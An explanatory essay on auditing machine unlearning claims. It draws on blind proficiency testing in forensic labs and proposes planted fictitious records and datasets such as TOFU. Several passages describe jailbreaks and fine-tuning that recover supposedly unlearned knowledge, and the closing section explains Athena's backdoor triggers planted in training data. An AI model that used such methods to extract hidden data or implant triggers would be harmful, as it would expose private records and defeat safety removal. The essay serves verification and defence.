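# Verifying machine unlearning claims with planted ground truth and blind testing

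## What a removal claim says and why it is hard to check

Machine unlearning refers to methods for removing the effect of particular training material from an AI model after training. Developers use it when a person asks for the deletion of private data, when a rights holder objects to the use of a work, or when a model could help someone build a weapon. A removal claim is a developer's statement that particular data or knowledge no longer influences a model. Such claims are hard to check, partly because the same statement can mean several different things.

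Suppose a company trained a language model on text that included the record of an invented patient, Ilka Morrow. The record gives her date of birth (14 March 1987), her diagnosis (epilepsy) and the location of her clinic (Graz). Morrow asks for deletion, and the company replies that the model has forgotten her. The company may have deleted the file from its stored dataset, which has no effect on a model already trained on it, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) pointed out after a policy roundtable. It may have added a filter that blocks any answer containing her name; the Forum noted that "unlearning", broadly defined, can cover changes to any part of the system around a model. Or it may have altered the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, until the model stopped giving her diagnosis. A user who types Morrow's name into a chat window cannot tell whether the company added a filter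 or altered the weights.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper on generative AI policy, distinguishes between two aims that people call unlearning. One is to remove the effect of information from a model's parameters, and the other is to prevent certain outputs. Either can succeed without the other. A filter stops the output without changing the weights. A model with no trace of Morrow's record will still repeat her diagnosis if a user pastes it into the conversation.

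### Retraining as the yardstick

The formal accounts divide the training data, D, into two parts. The forget set, S, is the material that the model should lose, here Morrow's record. The retain set, D∖S, is everything else. The surest way to honour her request is full retraining, which means discarding the model and training a new one in the same way on the retain set alone. This new model is called the reference model.

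Fully retraining a large model is expensive, and most of the research is about avoiding it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that plans for deletion in advance by splitting the training data into separate shards, training a sub-model on each and combining the sub-models. A deletion then requires retraining only one sub-model. This is still exact unlearning, but it helps only developers who built the model that way from the start. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model's weights, with the aim of getting close to the model that retraining would have produced. A simple version, gradient ascent, runs the usual training step in reverse on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it.

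How close is close enough? Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate the standard answer, which Neel and colleagues gave in 2021 and which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one record. An unlearning procedure U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set S within it and every set R of possible weights, both of these hold:

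Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) is the retrained one. U takes the original model, the forget set and the data, and returns the unlearned model. Pr is the probability over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. When both are zero, unlearning and retraining produce exactly the same distribution of models.

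Morrow's birthday shows how much the guarantee depends on the values of ε and δ. Let R be the set of all weight settings with which the model answers "14 March" when asked for the day and month. If retrained models guess blindly, they land in R about once in 365 times, or 0.27%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, an unlearned model may land there at most 0.4% of the time. Raising ε to 3 raises that limit to about 5.6%, roughly twenty times the rate of blind guessing. A developer who reports "(ε, δ)-unlearning" without giving the values has therefore told readers very little.

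The definition also applies to an unlearning procedure rather than to a single model. Training runs with different random seeds produce different weights, so the comparison is between the distribution of unlearned models and the distribution of retrained ones. An auditor normally receives one unlearned model and no retrained ones, which makes the two distributions hard to compare.

The definition also allows correct answers. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a retrained model may predict parts of the forget set correctly, because it generalises from the rest of its training data. They use Feldman's memorisation score, which is the probability that a model gives the right answer for an example when that example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. The score could be high for Morrow's birthday, but it is close to zero for the fact that Graz is in Austria,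 which her record also implies. A model that has properly lost her record should still place Graz in Austria.

### Removing examples and removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues mainly argue that "unlearning" has come to cover two problems with different correct solutions. Untraining reverses the effect of training on the particular examples in S, and its reference model is A(D∖S), as in the definition above. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate. Its reference model is A(D∖S_full), where S_full is every example of the concept in D, including those outside the forget set.

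They illustrate the difference between untraining and unlearning with a dataset of shapes that has many circles and few stars, and a forget set of two circles and one star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because many other circles remain in the training data, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of "circle or star", it gets all three wrong.

Morrow is asking for untraining. She wants the model to lose her record but keep the concept of epilepsy. Removing hazardous knowledge usually takes more than untraining. A developer who wants a model to lose the methods for making a pathogen more dangerous can collect some documents as a forget set, but the training data will hold the same knowledge in other documents, in fragments and in other words. Perfect untraining on the collected documents would satisfy the (ε, δ) definition but could leave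 the ability almost intact.

A test therefore misleads when it does not match the goal of the removal. Auditors of privacy deletion often use a membership inference attack, a statistical test of whether a given text was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this attack may find no sign of the forget set in a model that retains full knowledge of the subject. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data. In those experiments, methods that worked when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when it contained only some of them.

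The line between private data and hazardous knowledge is not perfectly sharp, though. If a local newspaper had printed Morrow's diagnosis and the article was also in the training data, untraining the clinic's record would leave the fact in the model. Her forget set has to include every copy, and then the two goals coincide. This is rarely possible for hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every passage that contributed. Researchers who work on language models that others have trained often do not know what was in the training data, so the documents in their forget sets may never have been there. Nobody could then train the reference model for hazardous knowledge, and an auditor needs another way to define success.

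### Hidden and removed knowledge

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal without using a reference model. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the correct answer) or 1949. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning had really removed the fact, the final weights in that world could differ from the actual ones through the randomness of training, but not in any predictable way because of the answer.

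In symbols, Y is the answer to the question, treated as a random variable, θ is the weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowledge of one quantity reveals about the other. For two equally likely answers it runs from 0 bits, when the weights give no clue, to 1 bit, when they settle the matter.

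This standard is strict. A model that declines to answer fails it if the date is still in the weights. So does a model trained to avoid "1948", since anyone who notices the avoidance can work out the answer. The standard applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Even with all WHO documents deleted, a model could use general knowledge to rule out a founding date a million years ago. Morrow's birthday is a suitable test fact, but her country of residence is not, because it can be guessed from the record of her clinic in Graz.

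Retraining without the forget set meets the criterion if that set contains every statement of the fact and nothing else in the data implies it, because the model then never trains on the answer. But a model can meet the criterion without being equivalent to a retrained one. For example, a model with randomly scrambled weights contains no information about Morrow, but it is useless. A removal claim therefore normally includes a second claim, often unstated, that the model has kept its performance on the retain set.

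Knowledge that fails the criterion but no longer shows up in ordinary use is hidden, meaning it is still in the weights but hard to elicit. Removed knowledge cannot be recovered from the weights. The difference matters because jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's restrictions) or fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can bring hidden knowledge back. Deeb and Roger cite a case in which changing only the format of the questions brought back supposedly unlearned material about Harry Potter. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on some of the "forgotten" facts restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on others.

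Nobody can directly compute I(U(θ); Y) for a large model, so an auditor can only attack the model and see what information the attack recovers. If the attack recovers unguessable facts, the information was still in the model, but if it recovers nothing, the information may be gone or the attack may have been too weak. This is why Deeb and Roger write only that low accuracy makes low mutual information probable. Evidence against a removal claim is therefore much easier to get than evidence for one.

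### Who makes removal claims, and under what duty

In the European Union, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, a person can require the organisation in charge of their personal data to erase it "without undue delay" on certain grounds. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists these grounds, which include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing and data no longer needed for its purpose.

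Article 17 concerns personal data, and national authorities had no common position on whether a trained model contains any. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, addressed the question in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The Board accepts that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting someone's data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board wants that assessment to consider direct access to the model as well as its answers.

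This standard concerns what an attacker could extract with reasonable effort. It is looser than Deeb and Roger's because it excludes information that would take unreasonable effort to recover, but it is much stricter than checking that a chatbot does not disclose the information. Where processing was unlawful, authorities can order the erasure of part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model itself. The Board says less about unlearning. Among the measures that go beyond legal requirements, it lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", treating removed and hidden data alike.

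The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacks reasonable means to identify the person it concerns, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. If this became law, a developer might argue that the GDPR does not cover its weights and that nobody can demand erasure from them. The European Parliament was still working on the data protection part of the package in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

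In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which covered algorithms derived from illegally collected Facebook data. A settlement with the photo app company Everalbum followed in 2021. The FTC had alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of users who had closed their accounts, and the order gave the company ninety days to delete both those photos and the models it had built from its users' uploads.

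The FTC has since become less inclined to use this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador described deletions of data and algorithms in March 2026 as "the more extreme measures", though he ruled nothing out. On the same day, the FTC published a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that did not require it to delete any data. The agency has not stopped ordering data deletion altogether. In June it told an education technology company to delete data the company did not need (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

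OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026 and told a congresswoman's office nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. If a company says it has deleted a whole model, an auditor doesn't have to work out what remains in the weights, but also has no model to test. The auditor would need to check whether copies survive and whether other models were derived from the deleted one. The outlet described that as unknown in Clarifai's case.

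In September 2026 Suno, which generates songs from text prompts, released its v6 models and retired the earlier ones. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said that v6 was "trained entirely from scratch" on different data, with nothing from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). Both labels are suing Suno over the training of its past models. Brody's statement is a claim of retraining, on paper the strongest kind of removal claim. But Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno also used technical and preference "learnings" from the earlier models. Suno says that its user data consists of preferences, meaning which of two generated songs a listener liked better. If those songs came from the old models, the disputed recordings could have influenced v6 through those preferences. Whether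 that influence should count depends on whether the forget set includes data derived from the recordings as well as the recordings themselves. Brody's statement does not settle the question, and an outsider cannot settle it without the training records.

Other promises in the music business are vaguer. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports that AI developers like to assure musicians that a work can be removed later. It also quotes the policy writer Chris Castle's warning that leaving a work out of future training does not prove that an existing model has unlearned it. Castle is an advocate for artists, but there is little support for the developers' assurance in the technical literature so far. *No Encore* (Kim, 2026) presents the first application of unlearning techniques to a text-to-music model and calls the results preliminary.

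When an AI laboratory says that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, the concern is safety rather than any one person's right to erasure. The laboratory may have trained the model to refuse, filtered the training data beforehand, or applied approximate unlearning afterwards. Refusal training is the usual approach, but jailbreaks can defeat it. Deeb and Roger consider filtering and then fully retraining impractical at the scale of current datasets. Researchers have proposed unlearning as a substitute that would give more assurance than refusal. Unlearning gives that assurance only if it removes the knowledge from the weights, because a malicious user who can download or fine-tune the model could recover knowledge that is merely hidden.

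### What an auditor can see, and two ways to be wrong

How much of this an auditor can check depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only outputs and can ask for Morrow's birthday in a hundred phrasings. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, typically the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, so the auditor can see whether 14 March ranks above other dates even if the model never prints it. White-box access provides the full weights, so the auditor can examine the model's internal activity or train the model further.

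Xue and colleagues divide verification methods into behavioural ones, which analyse a model's responses, and parametric ones, which examine its parameters or quantities derived from them. They note that most machine learning services run on the provider's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect them. An auditor without that access can refute a removal claim by extracting the supposedly deleted record, but can do little to confirm that the weights retain no trace of it.

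A check can accept a removal claim that is untrue (a false pass) or reject one that is true (a false fail). A membership inference attack produces a false pass when it finds no trace of the forget set in a model that retains the hazardous knowledge. A test that looks only for the original wording can also produce one. Triantafillou and colleagues describe unlearned models that no longer produced the target text but gave the same content in paraphrase. An auditor produces a false fail by concluding that Morrow's record is still in the model because it places her in Austria, if a retrained model would have given the same answer based on the name of the clinic's city.

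A stricter threshold catches more untrue claims but also rejects more true ones, and the choice of test matters as much as the threshold. Xue and colleagues cite work by Jeon and colleagues in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another, and warn that providers could publish only the favourable results. To judge how far to trust a test, a regulator needs its rates of false passes and false fails. Ordinary removal claims cannot supply these rates, because the auditor does not know whether each claim is true and so never learns which verdicts were wrong.

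## How forensic laboratories are tested with samples whose answers are known

Mistakes can also easily go unnoticed in crime laboratories. When an analyst reports the alcohol level in a driver's blood, or decides that two bullets came from the same gun, nobody else knows the true answer. Laboratories therefore use proficiency tests, in which an analyst works on a sample whose answer somebody else already knows.

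### How a test works

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, runs such a test for blood alcohol. The laboratory's Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, buys tubes of blood to which an outside vendor has added a known amount of alcohol. The vendor supplies a certificate stating the concentration, which serves as the answer key. A staff member records the concentration, removes the vendor's label and packs three tubes into the kit that police use for drink-driving arrests.

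The staff member also invents a driver, using a name and date of birth generated by a website, a case number from the police records system, and an address from an online map of Houston. The kit then goes to the laboratory by the usual route, and an analyst measures the blood as if it came from a real driver. The result is satisfactory if the vendor's figure falls within the measurement uncertainty of the reported concentration.

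Laboratories establish the known answers differently for other kinds of evidence. For fingerprints, staff volunteers leave prints on objects, and their reference prints are stored in the local police database under false names. For firearms, staff fire the bullets themselves. If they use more than one gun, they mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink that the examiner cannot see (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022, *Blind testing in firearms*).

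The recorded answer can be wrong even when a sample is made for the test. The Quality Division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine while preparing it, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In the firearms tests, 12 bullet comparisons were left out of the results because staff had not marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

### Declared and blind tests

The Houston blood sample is a blind test because it looks like ordinary work. Most laboratories rely on declared tests, which a commercial vendor sends out labelled as tests. These are still useful because an outsider scores the answers and many laboratories receive comparable items.

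People who know they are being watched tend to behave differently, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced its blind programme, its quality director, Lori Wilson, said analysts taking a test are likely to be "hypersensitive", even though the laboratory's policy was to treat tests like routine work. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) cites research showing that examiners spend extra time on tests.

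Test samples can also differ from those in real cases. Mejia and colleagues cite a finding that the fingerprints in one vendor's tests were clearer than those in casework. A declared test may also cover only one step, such as comparing two prints, and so miss any mistake in receiving the evidence or writing the report. Vendors have little reason to make their tests harder. Scurich and Albright (2026) note in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the president of Collaborative Testing Services, a major vendor, acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

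The best direct comparisons of declared and blind testing come from outside crime laboratories. Mejia and colleagues describe two studies from the 1970s, in which researchers sent both declared and blind samples to 24 and 10 drug-testing laboratories. In both studies the laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples. False alarms (reports of a drug that was not there) were more common in the blind samples in one study and less common in the other. A 2001 study of blood lead testing at two large state laboratories also found more errors on blind samples. So a declared test probably understates how much a laboratory misses, but the evidence on false alarms is mixed.

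Drug testing also adopted blind tests early. US military drug laboratories have run them since the 1980s, and federal guidelines for workplace drug testing require participating laboratories to use them. Forensic science has been slower. In 2009 the National Research Council of the US National Academies recommended that forensic laboratories include blind tests where appropriate. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology urged laboratories to pursue blind testing vigorously and expected wide use, at least in large laboratories, within five years. But it thought requiring blind tests was unrealistic for the time being, because nobody had yet designed and evaluated the procedures. In 2014, according to Mejia and colleagues, 98% of US forensic laboratories ran proficiency tests of some kind but only 10% ran blind ones, down from more than 20% in 2002.

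### The Houston programme

Houston began blind testing in toxicology in September 2015, added firearms and seized drugs before the end of that year, and had reached its other sections by June 2018. Analysts knew they would receive tests but not which cases were tests. By 2018 Houston aimed for blind tests to equal 5% of the cases each section completed, which meant one firearms case and about 30 drug samples a month.

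Between September 2015 and the end of 2018 the Quality Division submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. Forty of the 901 were firearms "blind verifications", in which a second examiner works without seeing the first examiner's conclusion but knows about the exercise. Excluding those 40, analysts recognised 51 of 861 tests, or about 6%. The rate was much higher for seized drugs (31 of 284) and firearms (3 of 25) than for fingerprint comparison (1 of 107).

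The clues that gave tests away were often trivial. Some forms looked too neat to be a police officer's, so staff began filling them in with their non-dominant hand. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", though she had never examined it before.

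The laboratory wants analysts to report when they suspect that a sample is a test. A correct guess earns a Starbucks gift card, and a wrong one costs a dollar, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). The reward also encourages analysts to look harder for tests. Since the laboratory can count only the suspicions that analysts report, the true number may be higher than 51.

The perfect score should also be interpreted with care, because "satisfactory" did not always mean that the laboratory had reached the true answer. In one test, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the drug analysis made that work impossible. The laboratory later added another check, but the case does not appear as a failure in the totals.

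Fingerprint searches show the problem on a larger scale. The laboratory counted an examiner's work as satisfactory if the database search did not list the true donor, since the examiner never had the right print to compare. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), a summary from a US research centre for forensic statistics, covers 376 prints that Houston submitted in 144 blind cases. Examiners made no false matches, and they missed the right candidate only twice when the search listed it. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints although the donor was in the database. A declared test of print comparison would not have revealed that the system as a whole did poorly even though the examiners did well.

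The programme is still running. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026), the Quality Division submitted 350 blind tests in 2024. Staff from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation later visited to learn about the programme, after an allegation of data manipulation. An analyst who invents results can make the paperwork look perfect, and Mejia and colleagues consider blind testing one of the few ways to detect such fabrication.

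### How inconclusive answers flatter an error rate

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result, or judge an item unfit for comparison.

Neuman and colleagues report on 51 blind firearms cases from December 2015 to June 2021, which produced 570 determinations. None was unsatisfactory, and no examiner matched items from different guns or eliminated items from the same gun. But examiners gave inconclusive answers in 225 of the 558 determinations for which the true answer was known, or 40.3%. The abstract describes this figure as a share of the comparisons whose true answer was identification or elimination, which is not quite right because the 558 include 29 items unfit for comparison. Without those, the share is 225 of 529, or 42.5%.

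The laboratory accepts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound, so a section can leave two-fifths of its comparisons unresolved and still have no errors. Even an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero.

A test's error rate can depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Scurich and Albright analysed a declared test from 2023 in which Collaborative Testing Services asked examiners whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a known bullet. None did. Almost everyone eliminated one of the four, which came from an obviously different type of gun. For the other three, the examiners gave 840 answers: 161 false identifications, 272 correct eliminations and 407 inconclusives. The table gives the error rate under three scoring rules, alongside the Houston results for items from different guns.

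| How inconclusive answers count | Houston: 143 comparisons (Neuman and colleagues) | 2023 test: 840 answers (Scurich and Albright) |
|---|---|---|
| As acceptable answers | 0% | 19% |
| Left out of the calculation | 0% | 37% |
| As errors | 74% | 68% |

Vendors can also score examiners against the group's consensus instead of the known truth. In the 2023 test, the most common answer for all three of these bullets was "inconclusive", so consensus scoring could have penalized the examiners who correctly eliminated them.

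Neuman and colleagues defend inconclusive answers because some bullets are too damaged to support any conclusion, and examiners forced to choose would make mistakes. They compare the inconclusive category to the detection limit of a chemical test. They also note that Houston deliberately submits difficult items, so its rate may be higher than in real casework. But the statistician Maria Cuellar told Undark that a student who answered "inconclusive" in an exam would plainly not know the answer.

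Both have a point, and the two cases can be separated by deciding before the test which items contain enough information for an answer. An inconclusive answer is then correct for a badly damaged bullet but a miss for a clear one. Houston did not consistently record this in advance, as Neuman and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can now divide its 225 inconclusive answers this way.

Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the comparisons between different guns but only 31% of those from the same gun. This pattern would put suspects whose guns had not fired the bullet at a disadvantage, because examiners would usually have answered "inconclusive" when the correct answer would have helped to clear them.

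Knowing about a test may make "inconclusive" answers more common. In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, working with Stout and other Houston staff, published a further analysis of the Houston data. Three of the 11 firearms examiners had recognised some of the mock samples. Undark reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised that a case was a test. Declared tests could therefore understate the error rate in ordinary work for two reasons. The drug laboratories seem to have taken more care when they knew about a test, and the firearms examiners may have taken fewer risks.

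The finding is contested. The psychologist Max Guyll told Undark that several problems with the data prevent firm conclusions, and the journal's editor said in 2026 that the journal had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper. Stout is cautious because the numbers are small and the laboratory set up the programme for quality control. Examiners were also not assigned at random to recognise a test, and a sample that looked odd enough to be recognised as one may also have been harder to compare.

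Comparisons across studies don't answer the question either. *A call for open science in forensics* puts the inconclusive rate at well over 40% in Ames II, a large study of firearms examiners, while a survey cited by Undark suggests about 20% in casework. Houston's inconclusive rate in blind tests is close to the Ames II figure, which could be due to Houston's difficult samples or to other differences between the studies.

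### Why few laboratories do this

In late 2018 Mejia and colleagues brought together directors and quality managers from seven laboratory systems to discuss the obstacles to blind testing. Money was an obvious one, since laboratories would need to fund blind tests in addition to the declared tests they already buy. Houston's figures suggest that the cost of supplies is manageable. In 2018 it spent about $30,000 on materials for blind tests and $28,000 on commercial tests. Almost all of the $30,000 went on blood tubes, and the firearms tests required no spending on supplies. Labour is the larger commitment, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Mejia and colleagues suggest that laboratories could share materials and buy them jointly.

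Realistic samples are harder to buy, because analysts know which drugs turn up in which neighbourhoods and which officers make only large seizures, so an outside vendor would struggle to fool them. Each time Houston's analysts have recognised a test, the laboratory has learned from it. The police also give it drugs and guns that they would otherwise destroy. Stout told Undark that his staff are still working out how to make bullets that look as if they have passed through a person and hit a wall.

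Keeping a test secret depends on police officers outside the laboratory, who have to lend their names to the requests. An officer who is friendly with an analyst might hint that a case is a test. Houston's case software lets the Quality Division submit a request in an officer's name and hides the test from everyone else. Staff then tell the officer about the request, because an officer who didn't recognise the case when an analyst called might expose the test. Secrecy also makes it easier for a test to be mistaken for a real case. In 2025 the laboratory reported to the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) that it had accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from blind tests to CODIS, the national DNA database.

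The remaining obstacle is cultural. Examiners in several disciplines have historically claimed to make no errors, and directors fear that lawyers will use a failed test against them in court. The people at the meeting agreed that a programme needs support from senior management. Mejia and colleagues recommend the attitude of airlines, which treat a crash in a simulator as a chance to learn. Examiners may object to blind tests less than their managers expect. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* reports a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, in which those whose laboratories used blind tests viewed them more favourably than the others did. Experience with the tests may have improved examiners' opinions of them, or laboratories with willing staff may be more likely to adopt them.

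### From laboratories to removal claims

An auditor could test a developer's deletion process by inventing a patient, such as Ilka Morrow, getting her record into the training data, and later asking the developer to delete it, much as the Houston staff invent a driver and send in the blood. This would test both the unlearning method and the rest of the process, including whether anyone reads the request and finds every copy of the record. The test works only if the developer cannot tell which requests are tests.

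The auditor needs testing too, because a method for finding leftover knowledge can fail, just as a blood test can. A supervisor could prepare models that are known to contain a given fact, contain it in hidden form, or lack it, then give them to the auditor and count the wrong verdicts.

Both firearms examinations and unlearning audits will produce inconclusive results. A firearms section's error rate looks better when every "inconclusive" is accepted, and a developer's failure rate will look better in the same way if the auditor counts a model's refusals to discuss Morrow as successful deletions.

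The analogy fails because a developer may gain directly from a false pass, which saves the cost of retraining and ends the complaint. A forensic laboratory does not usually gain from a wrong answer, though it may not be entirely neutral, since most state and local crime laboratories in the US are led by law enforcement officials or report to them, according to Mejia and colleagues. Houston can pay its analysts to point out the tests they recognise. A developer that recognised Morrow's record as a test would do better to say nothing, remove that record thoroughly and go on neglecting the real requests, so its score would not measure how it handles them.

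The answer key is also weaker in an unlearning audit. The amount of alcohol in a tube does not depend on the analyst, so the vendor's certificate is enough to check the report. Deletion, however, is supposed to change the model. The auditor knows what Morrow's record said and that it went into the training data, but not whether the weights still contain that information after the developer claims to have removed it. The auditor therefore has to score the developer with a detection method that itself makes errors.

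## Planting material whose status the auditor knows

Suppose an auditor checks a deletion using a real patient's record, and the model still gives the patient's diagnosis. The developer may have failed to remove the record, but the model may instead have guessed a common illness or learned the diagnosis from a newspaper article that the deletion request did not cover. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, because the model may never have learned the record.

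Researchers who build tests from data about real people have the same problem. *Confess What You Know* (2026) notes that such tests usually rely on unstructured text about a person, which makes it hard to isolate what the model memorised. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) also found no public dataset of real private records, largely because privacy law prohibits releasing one.

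An auditor can avoid both problems by inventing the material. Ilka Morrow does not exist, so a model can only have learned about her from the record the auditor planted. If the auditor also draws her details at random, the model's chance of guessing them correctly is known.

### Strings, watermarks and invented facts

The simplest planted item is a random string of characters. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, proposed that authors watermark their documents before publishing them, by adding such strings or replacing some letters with near-identical Unicode characters. Because authors pick the watermark at random, they can test statistically whether a model trained on the documents and limit the test's false positive rate. Wei, Wang and Jia also looked for hashes, long strings that computers use to identify files, in the training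 data of BLOOM-176B, a large open model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times.

A watermark can also consist of ordinary words. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in each sentence with others. These marks can show that a model trained on a document, but they contain no fact an auditor could ask about.

Invented facts do. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, made up a dish called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They had one language model list plausible values for each detail, chose among them at random, and had another model write many different documents about the pie. To test whether a model had learned the facts, they compared its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, on the true statement and on 1,000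 control statements with other details, such as "Heritage Pie is from France". The score is

z = (loss on the planted fact − mean loss on the controls) / standard deviation of the control losses

A score below about −1.7 would occur by chance 5% of the time. In small models trained on 100 million tokens (words or word fragments), the planted fact's score reached that threshold at every document length once the training data included 256 documents about the pie.

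The varied wording also helps the documents survive data cleaning. Developers routinely delete repeated passages, and a standard filter removed about half the copies of an identical planted text. The same filter removed none of the pie documents, because their longest shared phrase was too short and too rare to trigger it.

### Fictitious authors and fake private records

The best-known set of invented people is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote 20 question–answer pairs about each of its 200 invented authors. In a trial with 50 authors, the researchers let GPT-4 choose the details. Most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers", so a model could have guessed many of the answers without seeing the biographies. For the final version, the researchers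 fixed each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took title words from a database of real books.

To use TOFU, a researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors. The forget set is 2, 10 or 20 of them (40, 200 or 400 question–answer pairs), and the rest form the retain set. The researcher also asks the model about real authors and general facts to check for wider damage. A second model, fine-tuned without the forget set, serves as the reference model. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) used TOFU to compare six unlearning methods in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*.

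Fixing the details did not make the authors fully independent of one another. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that TOFU contains correlations that let a model generalise from the retain set to the forget set. An auditor could mistake that generalisation for leftover knowledge.

Hu and colleagues reduced this risk with their Fake Private Information set. They paired each of 20 first names with 20 last names to make 400 people. Each person has a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. Each attribute has four differently worded questions, so the set has 400 × 4 × 4 = 6,400 question–answer pairs. Knowing one person's insurance number doesn't help in guessing that person's year of birth or anyone else's insurance number.

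Some attributes are much easier to guess than others. A blind guess is right one time in 8 for blood type and one in 31 for year of birth, but only one in 17.6 million for a postcode and one in a billion for an insurance number. A single correct blood type is therefore weak evidence that a model kept a record, while a single correct postcode is close to proof.

Before deleting anything, Hu and colleagues confirmed that their fine-tuned model reproduced every answer word for word. Each forget set is one attribute of a person picked at random from a group with the same first name, and the retain set is the same attribute for others in the group. For example, the unlearning method has to remove one Angelina's postcode but keep the other Angelinas' postcodes. A model they trained without the deleted items scored at about chance on them, so the names and other records had not revealed the answers.

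### Athena: checking a deletion with a private trigger

TOFU and the Fake Private Information set are laboratory tools, where the researcher who plants the items also trains the model. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for people who only supply data to a company and query its model. The test uses a backdoor, a pattern in the input that makes a model give a particular wrong answer.

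Athena was built for classifiers, models that assign each input a label such as "cat" or "truck". Each participating user secretly picks a trigger pattern and a target label at random. For images the trigger is typically four pixels set to a fixed value, and for text it is four replaced words near the end. The user adds the trigger to some of their samples, changes the labels of those samples to the target label, and uploads everything as usual. The model learns to give that label to inputs that contain the trigger, and behaves almost normally on other inputs.

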